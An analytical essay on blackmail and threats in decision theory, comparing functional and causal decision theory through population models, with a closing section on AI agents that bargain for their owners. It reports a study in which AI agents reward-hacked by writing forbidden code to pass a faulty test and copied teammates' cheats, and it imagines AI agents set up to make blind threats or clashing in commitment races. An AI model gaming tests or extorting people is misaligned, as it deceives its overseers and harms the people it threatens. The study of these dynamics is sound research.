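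*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory, finds this advice insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

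Schwarz's blackmailer is a selective threatener who has made a rare mistake. The two theories disagree less about blind committers. In 2022, a defender of functional decision theory argued below Schwarz's post that the theory recommends paying if some blackmailers threaten everyone and the demand is small enough. Schwarz accepted that this could happen, but pointed out that the theory still recommends refusing a blackmailer who predicts reliably enough.

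In the threat model, if a target can't tell the two kinds of threatener apart, refusing is the better policy only if blind committers make up less than L/D of those who would threaten a yielder. If the demand is $1 and the harm is worth $100,000, that limit is one in 100,000. If one such blackmailer in 50,000 threatens blindly, both theories recommend paying the dollar. The theories differ if there are no blind committers and the blackmailer wrongly threatens only one refuser in a million. Refusers then lose 10 cents on average and payers lose $1, but the one refuser in a million who is blackmailed suffers the full $100,000 harm.

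Whether refusal wins, as its defenders often say it does, depends on whom the comparison includes. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, for instance, argues that a simple calculation shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail. Among people who have received a real threat, however, payers always do better. Refusers can come out ahead only if the calculation also includes everyone whom threateners left alone.

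Whether refusing is rational also depends on which threateners are around. Schwarz makes this point with a variation on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people disposed to leave some money behind. In the variation, the predictor rewards those who would have taken all the money in the original puzzle. Schwarz asks how anyone could know which predictor they are more likely to meet. The two environments are less far-fetched in the case of threats, since selective threateners reward a disposition to refuse and blind committers punish it.

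Schwarz suggests resisting blackmail by caring about something besides the money. A proud target who would give up more than 4 to avoid submitting can refuse a blind committer without violating causal decision theory, and selective threateners will leave that target alone. But a proud target who refuses a blind committer still suffers the material harm of 6.

### A good disposition and a bad choice

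A disposition can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to a bad choice. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* accepts that people who would never pay a reliable blackmailer are better off, but maintains that anyone who is blackmailed should pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the dispute by treating functional decision theory as a theory of commitment. On this reading, people should commit now to whatever they would have wanted to commit to earlier, and whether each resulting act is rational is a separate question.

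The essay relates this proposal to the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of "rational irrationality." Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then the threatener forgets about the change, demands a coconut, and carries out the threat when the former slave refuses. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one.

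A threatener who has forgotten that the target will refuse is, for that moment, a blind committer. In Parfit's story, the slave's disposition to refuse had already been worth having because it ended the slavery. If the threatener had been blind from the start, the disposition would have led only to the explosion. Calling refusal a commitment therefore doesn't give a lone target a reason to refuse blind committers, because nobody gains by committing against someone who ignores commitments. The reason has to come from the effect of refusal on other threats.

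### Where blind committers come from

People dodge falling rocks, and dodging doesn't cause more rocks to fall. But someone might decide to act like a rock, carrying out a threat however the target responds, because people dodge rocks. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that refusal is a response to that earlier decision, even if the person who made it can no longer reconsider. Threateners could try to hide the decision and pass for natural rocks, but if most apparent rocks began as calculating people, targets will learn to suspect them all and the disguise will stop working.

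How much this matters depends on the fraction a of blind committers that would remain even if every target refused. Suppose all targets follow the same policy and can't tell where a threatener came from. Refusing then loses 6a for every 2 that yielding loses, so refusal is the better joint policy if a is below one third. In the population model, a is the residue, m/c, because every threatener becomes a blind committer if all targets yield. With m = 0.03, a is 1% when c = 3 and exceeds one third only when c is below 0.09, the limit found earlier.

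So the commenter is right that blind committers can depend on how targets behave, even though each one ignores its own target. But in the population model, refusal works by discouraging later threateners from copying blind committers, not by changing past decisions, so a causal decision theorist can accept all of this.

The 2025 post describes a possible loophole. A target could refuse most apparent rocks but yield to those who committed themselves before realising that the target would make this exception. The exception seems harmless because the prospect of the target yielding couldn't have encouraged them to commit. But the post raises the concern that the exception would make committing in ignorance a winning strategy and restart the problem.

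The population model supports this worry, because a type can spread without anybody foreseeing its success. Suppose someone becomes a blind committer by accident, and targets give in because the commitment wasn't calculated. That person earns 2 per encounter, and others copy the method. Those who copy it because it succeeds may not qualify for the exception, but those who pick it up as a habit, without thinking about targets, do. Targets can therefore safely make the exception only for threateners whose success nobody will imitate.

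### Refusing just often enough

A target can also give in only some of the time. Yudkowsky has defended a bargaining rule under which people sometimes give in to unfair demands, but not often enough to make those demands profitable. Suppose two people are dividing $10, the responder considers $5 fair, and the proposer offers $4, which would leave the proposer with $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better by offering a fair split. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the responder accepts it with a probability slightly below 5/9.

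The same rule applies to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, a crash gives each −100, and tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If one driver has committed to going straight and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects

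5p − 100(1 − p).

This is below 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97%. The second driver can therefore swerve 97% of the time without making the commitment worthwhile.

With the usual threat payoffs, a target following the rule refuses just over 40% of the time. This matches the refusal threshold because a blind committer earns the same on average whether 40% of targets always refuse or every target refuses 40% of the time.

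The rule is a compromise for a target who meets a blind committer, with an average loss of about 3.6. If threateners calculate perfectly and respond to the slightest disadvantage, hardly anyone will make threats, and a target who meets someone who still does will lose less than a strict refuser would. But the rule works badly if threateners learn by imitation and new blind committers keep appearing. The table assumes that all targets refuse with the same probability and that m = 0.03.

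| Probability of refusal | Blind committer's average payoff | Residue or remaining share | Target's loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | −0.05 | 60% | 2.18 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 6% | 0.24 |
| 60% | −1 | 3% | 0.13 |
| 80% | −2 | 1.5% | 0.08 |
| 100% | −3 | 1% | 0.06 |

At a 41% refusal rate, threatening is only slightly unprofitable, so newcomers arrive almost as fast as blind committers give up. Targets end up losing more than the 2 per encounter they would lose if they all paid. Their long-run loss keeps falling as they refuse more often, so the best joint policy in this model is to refuse every time.

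Luck can also make blind commitment look profitable when it loses slightly on average. After ten threats against targets who refuse 41% of the time, about 36% of blind committers will have met three refusals or fewer and made a profit. People who copy them will wrongly conclude that blind commitment pays. This can't happen if targets always refuse, because then no blind committer makes a profit.

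The rule also requires targets to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the threatener loses 1 instead of 3 by carrying out the threat, a target has to refuse more than 67% of the time to make the threat unprofitable. Refusing only 41% of the time leaves the threatener with an average profit of 0.77. A target who knows nothing about these figures can be sure of making the threat unprofitable only by always refusing.

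Haggling causes another difficulty. Suppose a proposer with $10 offers $1, then offers $5 if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts the first offer with a probability of 5/9, the proposer keeps about $7.20 on average, well above the fair share of $5. Extortionists can exploit the same weakness by lowering their demands after a refusal, so the target has to either treat each refusal as final or take later offers into account from the start.

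### One refuser among many

What is best for all targets together may still be a bad choice for each of them. If one of N targets switches from yielding to refusing, a blind committer's average payoff per encounter falls by only

(G + c)/N,

which is 0.005 if N is 1,000. But the refuser bears the whole extra loss of D − L = 4 whenever a blind committer makes a threat.

Refusal is therefore a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they help to provide it. Suppose the other 999 targets refuse and 1% of threateners are blind committers. One more refuser eventually reduces that percentage very slightly, which saves the targets a combined total of about 0.1 for every encounter each of them has. The refuser gives up an average of 0.04 per encounter, which is less than the group saves but far more than the refuser's own part of the saving, 0.0001.

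The calculation changes if many targets choose together, as members of a trade association might. Suppose a group that always acts as one contains a fraction w of all targets. Refusing is better for the group in the long run if w is above 40% when everyone outside it refuses, or above about 42% when everyone outside it yields. Just above 42%, though, blind committers disappear very slowly, and the group suffers heavy losses first. When w is 60%, the blind committers' share eventually drops to 3%, and group members lose 0.18 per encounter instead of 2. Yielders outside the group lose only 0.06, so members still have a reason to leave.

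Causal decision theory can treat targets as a group when one person controls them or a contract binds them. Functional decision theory also groups targets who have no contact with each other but decide by the same procedure. If 60% of targets decide in exactly the same way, each can reason that if they refuse, all the others in that 60% will too. A causal decision theorist among them would give in, because their own choice has no effect on what the others do.

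| Situation once the threat has arrived | Causal decision theory | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| One-off threat from someone who threatens everybody | Pay | Pay |
| One-off threat from a predictor who almost never threatens refusers | Pay | Refuse |
| One of 1,000 independent targets, with later threateners watching | Pay | Pay |
| The same, but 60% of targets share one decision procedure | Pay | Refuse |
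| Binding agreement that fines anyone who pays more than 4 | Refuse | Refuse |

It is hard to say when two targets share a procedure in the required sense. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that two people can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that, even for two very similar people, nobody has explained what it would mean for one person's choice to settle the other's, beyond ordinary statistical correlation. Even if such a link exists, it justifies refusing blind committers in this model only if it covers at least about 40% of targets.

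DiGiovanni also argues that causal decision theorists can get many of the same benefits by committing in advance. A causal decision theorist who expects threats next year has good reason to sign an agreement now if enough others sign. But the agreement must still be binding when a threat arrives, because each signatory would then gain 4 by breaking it.

### Threateners can reason the same way

A threatener can also choose a policy first and wait for targets to adjust, which reverses the order considered so far. DiGiovanni objects that people who recommend refusing unfair demands often assume that the other side will choose its best response. Targets refuse to do this because it would let others exploit them. A threatener may reason the same way and make demands regardless of what targets do. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems,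 have been working on this problem.

A small game shows the symmetry between threatener and target. Each side either adapts to the other or ignores it. An adaptable target gives in to a threatener who commits blindly, and an adaptable threatener leaves alone a target who always refuses. Suppose that if both adapt, each gets its way half the time. In each pair of payoffs, the threatener's comes first.

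| Threatener | Target adapts | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Commits blindly | 2, −2 | −3, −6 |

A threatener does better to commit blindly if it thinks that fewer than a quarter of targets always refuse, and a target does better to always refuse if it thinks that fewer than a fifth of threateners are blind. Suppose a threatener estimates that 15% of targets always refuse, and a target estimates that 10% of threateners commit blindly. Each does best, by its own estimate, to ignore the other. If they meet, the threatener loses 3 and the target loses 6, although neither made a mistake in reasoning.

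An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, so learning about a threat can't weaken its resolve. But DiGiovanni argues that if both sides reason this way, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that letting its actions depend on what others do helps an agent avoid some conflicts but makes it easier to exploit. Whether that is better overall depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

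Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents do not need to avoid information, because they can learn about a threat and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect the response. A commenter on the essay showed how the problem recurs in Chicken. If one driver would swerve for a machine that always goes straight, the other has a reason to become such a machine. The first driver can prevent this by refusing to swerve for machines, but refusing makes the first driver such a machine too.

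Despite the symmetry, one side eventually wins in a population. If both sides copy successful strategies under the replicator rule, the game above has two stable outcomes. Either every target refuses and threateners leave them alone, or every threatener commits blindly and targets give in. Which outcome the population reaches depends on the starting share of each type and on the losses from a clash. When both unyielding types are rare at first, refusers win only if their share of targets is at least 1.3 times the blind committers' share of threateners. Refusers need this head start because a clash hurts a target more than a threatener.

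### Commitment races

If whoever commits first gets the better outcome, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo calls agents who care only about the future consequences of their choices bullies and cowards, because they threaten anybody who seems likely to give in and give in to anybody who has already committed. In Chicken, such a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window first. If both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

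An agent commits "first" here if its opponent learns of the commitment before choosing, regardless of which agent committed earlier. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment and feel forced to give in, so it has an incentive to commit while it still knows very little. That makes foolish commitments more likely. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that both commit to punishing bullies but use different textbook formulas for a fair bargain. Each sees the other's idea of fairness as bullying, and they end up at war.

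Yudkowsky replied that such races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He would apply the same rule to a demand for $6 out of $10 regardless of who committed first, so committing first would bring no advantage. He also admitted that he had no general theory that implies this answer. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle the problem well, but was less confident about the AI systems that people will actually build.

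Yudkowsky's answer works when opponents want as much money as possible and know how he will respond, but blind committers don't use that knowledge. An opponent could also use the same rule to punish people for insisting on $5, hoping they will come to see $4 as fair. Both sides would then be trying to teach each other without learning anything themselves.

### Ways to break the symmetry

The two sides have similar reasons to ignore each other, but targets can reduce what they lose in a clash, for example by backing up files that somebody might destroy. If D falls from 6 to 3 in the small game, refusers no longer need a head start. When both unyielding types are rare, refusers win unless the blind committers' share of threateners is more than about 2.4 times the refusers' share of targets. Halving the harm from each carried-out threat therefore also makes refusal more likely to spread.

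Cooperation may help targets too, since a large enough group benefits from its own refusals. But threateners can also cooperate, as the gangs with a shared reputation did. Another difference, DiGiovanni suggests, is that unfair demands usually carry more risk than fair ones because fewer people will accept them. This is a reason to expect fewer unfair demands, although someone with unusual values or beliefs may still take the risk.

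Kokotajlo thinks history may favour resistance, because people and other agents seldom start out purely calculating. Many have inherited or learned habits that protect them from exploitation, such as anger at unfair treatment. If bullies expect to meet many such people, they have less reason to commit to threats. The ultimatum experiments support this. But those habits developed in response to particular opponents and may not work against new kinds of threat.

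Other proposals try to limit the damage when commitments clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggests punishing an excessive demand in proportion to the excess. If both sides demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47% by the post's calculation, so a small disagreement wastes only 6% of the pie. Under the same formula, demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and demands of two thirds leave nothing. The method therefore helps people who roughly agree about what is fair, but most threateners and targets don't.

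Yudkowsky has proposed a kind of ladder, in which each side gradually accepts outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. The two sides can then agree before reaching the worst outcome, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. DiGiovanni objects that someone who expects the other side to back down may refuse to take part, because the other side might demand more once the danger of a damaging conflict is gone. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the ladder, which is hard.

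Another idea is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, so that both sides can discover a clash and withdraw. That would help two cautious parties who committed without knowing of each other's commitments, as a telephone call would have helped Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the post. It wouldn't help a target if the threatener learns of the clash and goes ahead anyway.

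## What follows for populations of AI systems?

The threat model needs only agents who make demands, agents who respond to them, and some way for each type to become more or less common, so it can describe AI agents that bargain for their owners. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Bob has handed some decisions to an AI agent and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business unless it leaves the local market. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a population of AI threateners when their targets refuse, so the effects in the table's last column are inferences from the model.

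| Quantity | Likely difference among AI agents | Inferred effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rate of blind committers (m) | Higher, because anyone can set one up | Larger residue |
| Cost of carrying out a threat (c) | Lower when software does the harm | Larger residue |
| Cost of reading a target (k) | Lower when code or past behaviour is open | More selective threateners, slightly fewer blind committers |
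| Rate at which yielders become refusers (n) | Higher when an operator retrains all its agents | Refusal lasts, so the residue stays near m/c |
| Speed at which each side changes | Depends on who updates the agents, and how often | Favours the slower side |

### New blind committers

One sentence of instructions may be enough to make an AI agent threaten everybody and never back down, while a person is hard to change in this way. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) made three types of agent from a single language model. They told one type to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the third to deceive where that helped. Instructing a model to make blind threats would presumably be about as easy, although some models may decline. If m were 0.3 instead of the earlier 0.03, the residue would be 10% instead of 1%.

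AI newcomers may also arrive in large batches. If a developer releases a model that turns out to threaten blindly, all its copies enter the population together. Blind committers could be absent for years and then suddenly make up 30% of threateners, a risk that can't be seen from an average share of 1%.

Agents may also learn to make blind threats by watching others, even if the threats fail. The closest evidence is about cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the tests, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most agents also copied a cheat that was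 marked as rejected in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

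If threats spread in this way, refusal would be less effective, because it relies on people no longer copying blind committers who lose. Suppose that non-threateners take up blind commitment at an extra rate of vb just from seeing it, where b is the share of blind committers. When all targets refuse, the residue becomes

m / (c − v).

With m = 0.03 and c = 3, the share of blind committers rises from 1% to 3% if v = 2. If v is above 2.97, they take over the whole population despite losing every time.

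Vaid did not study threats, and v could be much smaller for them. The cheats passed a test that honest code could not pass, and the agents lost nothing by cheating, whereas a threatener loses something when a threat is refused. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

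A tournament between AI agents could directly measure how common blind committers remain. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. In one, the researchers put a player who chose at random back into the population at every phase to stop the population from settling down. This works like an entry rate. A similar tournament could add threats and use a blind committer as the returning player.

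### The cost and harm of a carried-out threat

Software can delete files or publish secrets using almost no resources, so c is probably low for many AI threateners. They may still lose something afterwards, such as an account or the trust of trading partners. Targets can also raise c by retaliating.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with Alice and Bob, who each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000. According to the threshold formula, someone in her position loses money on average once 67% of targets refuse. If the button destroyed only $5 of her money, the threshold would be 99.5%.

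Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money but loses him another $1,000. If every refuser is certain to press it after an attack, the two thresholds fall to 29% and 33%. Automatic retaliation therefore makes the most difference against threats that cost little to carry out. But a refuser who retaliates loses $1,000 more than one who doesn't, and most of the benefit goes to other targets, so retaliation is hard to sustain for the same reason as refusal. Preparing to retaliate can also look like preparing to make threats.

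Oesterheld and colleagues instead try to reduce the harm to the target by giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra concern that threateners can aim at. Bob might tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of success as before. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

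In the threat model, this would reverse the owner's incentives. An owner whose agent yields still loses 2, but one whose agent refuses loses 0 instead of 6, so owners would have a reason to prefer refusal even against blind committers. However, owners might then train their agents to refuse surrogate threats more often than ordinary ones, and threateners who noticed would go back to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore aim for an agent that responds to both the same way. Some blind committers may also not notice the surrogate goal, or not care about it.

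The team tested several methods on 101 scenarios, using older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Simply explaining surrogate goals to the model worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether the message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated it into the equivalent ordinary threat, then answered that threat in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

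In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers then wrote prompts to produce more mixed behaviour and discourage giving in to pointless threats, so the main results don't show how often models yield by default. Still, a target who gives in to pointless threats lets the threatener choose whichever threat is cheapest to carry out, which lowers c even further.

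### Reading a target

Threateners can choose their targets more easily if they can read the targets' programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models predict whether each of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers replaced the programs' class names with uninformative ones, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models can presumably do better, but a real agent's response to a serious threat may be harder to predict.

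Refusal would be more likely to last if threateners could read targets easily and accurately. Suppose all targets refuse, and blind committers and selective threateners each enter at a rate of 0.03. If the payoff a threatener gives up to read a target (k) falls from 0.5 to 0.1, selective threateners rise from about 6% to 43% of the threatener population, and blind committers fall from about 1% to 0.6%. A refuser then loses about 0.03 per encounter, while a yielder would lose 0.86.

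That calculation assumes that selective threateners make no mistakes. In the next table, k is still 0.1, but they misjudge some refusers and some yielders, and they carry out the threat if a misjudged refuser says no.

| Share of targets misjudged | Selective threateners | Refuser's loss per encounter | Yielder's loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 7% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
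| 16% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At the error rates from the programming test, refusers have little or no advantage. Selective threateners lose more from misjudging refusers than from the effort of reading them, so few selective threateners remain and targets have little reason to refuse. The accuracy of reading therefore matters at least as much as the effort it takes.

A threatener who can download the target's model could rehearse a threat many times before making it. The result would apply to every copy with the same instructions, so the effort per target could be tiny. The target may also be able to read the threatener, and a visible commitment to carry out threats encourages targets to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner even between agents who can simulate each other perfectly. It also mentions an argument that being easier to predict can be an advantage. If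 AI systems could predict people perfectly while remaining opaque to them, the AI systems would recognise people's commitments, but people could not recognise theirs.

Some agents might choose not to read each other's programs even if doing so took no effort. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni asks why AI systems that can make conditional commitments might still make incompatible demands. Suppose that Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before he commits to his own. Alice can add a clause that demands more if he looked, because someone who looks probably means to adapt to her demand. Bob may expect this and commit without looking. He could instead commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands would otherwise be incompatible, but Alice's program can also demand more from programs of that kind.

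DiGiovanni doesn't claim that such clashes are inevitable, and the argument concerns bargaining in general. Applied to threats, it suggests that a threatener caught checking whether a target would refuse reveals that the answer matters, which gives the target a reason to refuse. Some threateners may therefore choose not to check. Making targets easy to read would then produce fewer selective threateners than the model predicts.

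DiGiovanni also doubts that AI systems could infer much about each other's commitments from past behaviour. Their earlier dealings may have involved lower stakes, and both sides may have changed their beliefs since. A target's record of refusing small demands may therefore be weak evidence of how it would respond to a ruinous threat.

### Training agents to refuse

An operator can retrain all its agents at once, whereas a company has to keep training its staff as people leave or forget. With the usual figures, blind committers alone would reduce refusal only slightly over 1,000 rounds, from 99% to about 98.5%. Retraining once every 1,000 rounds would be more than enough if nothing else weakened refusal.

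Training a particular response to threats may not take many examples. Oesterheld and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 on 69 of their scenarios and tested it on the other 32. It responded to surrogate threats much as it had responded to ordinary threats before the training. But the training also shifted the model's choices in situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, by roughly nine percentage points. Training an agent to refuse threats could similarly make it refuse reasonable offers.

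Later training could also undo refusal. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If an agent met blind committers during training and the reward depended only on its own losses, it would learn to give in to them.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to examine when this kind of training favours agents who reason about how to get reward over agents who do well without thinking about reward. In the model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at first.

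The model does not cover threats. If its result applies to them, varied training might produce targets who calculate that giving in to a blind committer leaves them better off than refusing, as well as threateners who stop when threats don't work. The first would weaken refusal and the second would make it work faster, so the overall effect on the residue of threateners is unclear.

The order of training could matter as well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's starting state affects later reinforcement learning, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Similarly, rare types grow slowly under the replicator rule even when they do well. If a model almost never gives in to threats, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward giving in. Training refusal first might therefore make refusal harder to remove later, though this is only an inference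 from simple models.

### Agents that adapt too quickly

A language model can change its behaviour within a conversation, long before anyone retrains it. In the threat model, the side that adapts more slowly has an advantage, and there is evidence of something similar in learning agents.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against varied opponents. The networks learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game and respond in their own interest. The researchers then stopped training one network, which could still adapt during each game, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took a larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

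Language models can also exploit an opponent who is learning. In one game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two ordinary learners averaged 2 points each. An agent that learned to influence how its opponent learned averaged 2.98, while the opponent averaged 1.01.

The agents in both experiments gained through repeated play, without making threats. Weis and colleagues' extorters could move towards mutual cooperation, which was a good outcome for them, but a target gains nothing from an extortionist except being left alone. For targets, the results suggest putting refusal somewhere that changes slowly, such as the model's training or a fixed rule, because a patient threatener can try to influence an agent that reconsiders the policy in every conversation.

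Threateners can also be slow to adapt to refusal. A forgotten program that keeps sending demands doesn't adapt at all, and stops only when its account runs out of money or somebody switches it off.

### When many targets are copies

Animals and people mostly decide separately whether to refuse a threat, but one AI model may decide for millions of targets. If its copies refuse together, they avoid much of the public-good problem. In the earlier calculation, a group gained from its own refusals if it contained more than about 42% of all targets. A single popular model might serve that share of users, though a trade association would struggle to control as large a share of firms.

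All the copies can also fail together, for example if somebody finds a wording that makes the model give in to threats, or if an update accidentally weakens its refusals. Suppose everyone else continues to refuse. If the model serves half of all targets, the other half still refuse after it fails, and blind committers lose an average of 0.5 per encounter. Their residual share rises to about 6%, but they don't take over. If the model serves 70%, only 30% still refuse, and blind committers gain an average of 0.5 per encounter. At 100 rounds per unit of time, they grow from 1% to 10% of threateners in about 170 rounds. If every target uses the model, the same growth takes about 80 rounds.

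So a model that makes up between 42% and 60% of targets is large enough to benefit from its own refusals, but too small to make blind threats profitable if it alone stops refusing. The exact range depends on the payoffs and assumes the other targets keep refusing. Several models trained in the same way could share a flaw, in which case they would count as one model.

However, copies don't always act alike. Oesterheld and colleagues asked each model about the same threat 20 times, and in some scenarios it gave in only some of the time. In Vaid's experiments, copies of the same model behaved very differently depending on whether they had seen a teammate's cheating. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating, just as a company's instructions might forbid paying extortionists. If agents share a record of their work, one payment that the company appears to accept could lead many other agents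 to pay. Warnings from honest agents may help. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

Targets who use different models still have a public-good problem. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games where selfish choices make everyone worse off. All the recent models chose selfishly when they played each game once. Two arrangements were especially good at producing cooperation. Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, and a mediator let players hand over their decisions. When successful models became more common under the replicator rule, cooperation under these and other arrangements increased further.

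Separate AI agents with selfish goals would probably also pay blind committers. A contract that fined them for paying might change that, and a mediator could refuse on behalf of every agent that had delegated the decision to it. But a threatener could also use a contract to make its threats easier to believe, by promising a third party a large sum if it ever backs down.

An operator might also divide its assets among many agents. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this could discourage threats if the agents coordinate perfectly, because a threatener could gain less from any one of them while risking retaliation by all. If they don't help each other, the threatener can attack them separately, and dividing the assets probably makes things worse.

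### When developers choose the types

In the model, blind committers become rare because they lose. But an AI agent's losses have this effect only if somebody responds to them. Suppose an operator keeps blind committers at 5% of threateners, whatever they lose, while the rest of the population follows the model. Blind committers then make up about 6% of threateners, and refusers lose 0.36 per encounter instead of 0.06. A higher c would reduce only the 1% that responds to losses.

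Developers can also remove a type much faster than selection would. If all the main developers trained their models not to make threats, fewer blind committers would appear by accident. People could still modify a downloadable model, so some blind committers would still be introduced deliberately.

Even if developers choose the types, selection can determine which choices last. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the replicator rule to average payoffs from ten runs to see how their three types of agent would compete. In a coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting shares. The agents made no threats, but the results show that agents with the same instructions can succeed in one setting and disappear in another.

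Competition between developers could also undermine refusal. If one model always refuses while its rivals always give in, its users lose more than everyone else, like the members of any group that refuses together. If enough of them switch to a rival, the share of targets who refuse falls below 40% and blind threats become profitable again. Copies solve the public-good problem within one model, but it remains between rival models. A refusal rule that applied to all developers would remove the advantage of giving in.

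### Does competition favour agents who refuse on principle?

Some people expect competition to favour *acausal* decision theories, which judge an action by more than what it causes. One of these, functional decision theory, recommends refusing some threats that causal decision theory recommends giving in to. If agents that follow acausal theories ended up richer than causal ones, advanced AI systems might come to refuse threats without anyone training them to.

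*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that there is no clear selection pressure toward acausal decision theories, because causal decision theorists can get much of the same benefit by committing in advance. Two causal agents can also cooperate by running programs that cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves.

The theories recommend different actions when agents had no chance to commit visibly beforehand. In *counterfactual mugging*, for example, a predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 on tails. An agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails can only lose money by paying. DiGiovanni expects selection to work against agents who pay in truly one-off cases like this. The post also cites Bell and colleagues (2021), who found that, under some assumptions, one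 kind of reinforcement learning can only settle on the choice that causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem.

A commenter objected that if causal agents have to commit to acting like followers of an acausal theory, competition seems to favour that theory. Another argued that if causal agents often turn themselves into functional decision theorists, causal decision theory is being outcompeted. DiGiovanni replied that causal agents have a reason to commit only when this influences other agents, which doesn't give them a reason to follow an acausal theory everywhere. A third commenter suggested that an AI system may have no definite decision theory until it adopts one, so an acausal theory could be its first.

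The threat model supports DiGiovanni on the narrower question of what selection rewards. Selective threateners leave refusers alone whatever their reasons for refusing, so a causal agent with a visible commitment to refuse does as well as a functional decision theorist. When blind committers threaten separate targets, a causal agent who pays does better than the targets who refuse. If agents compete individually, functional decision theorists who refuse in such cases would therefore become rarer, even though a population consisting only of them would lose less than a population of payers.
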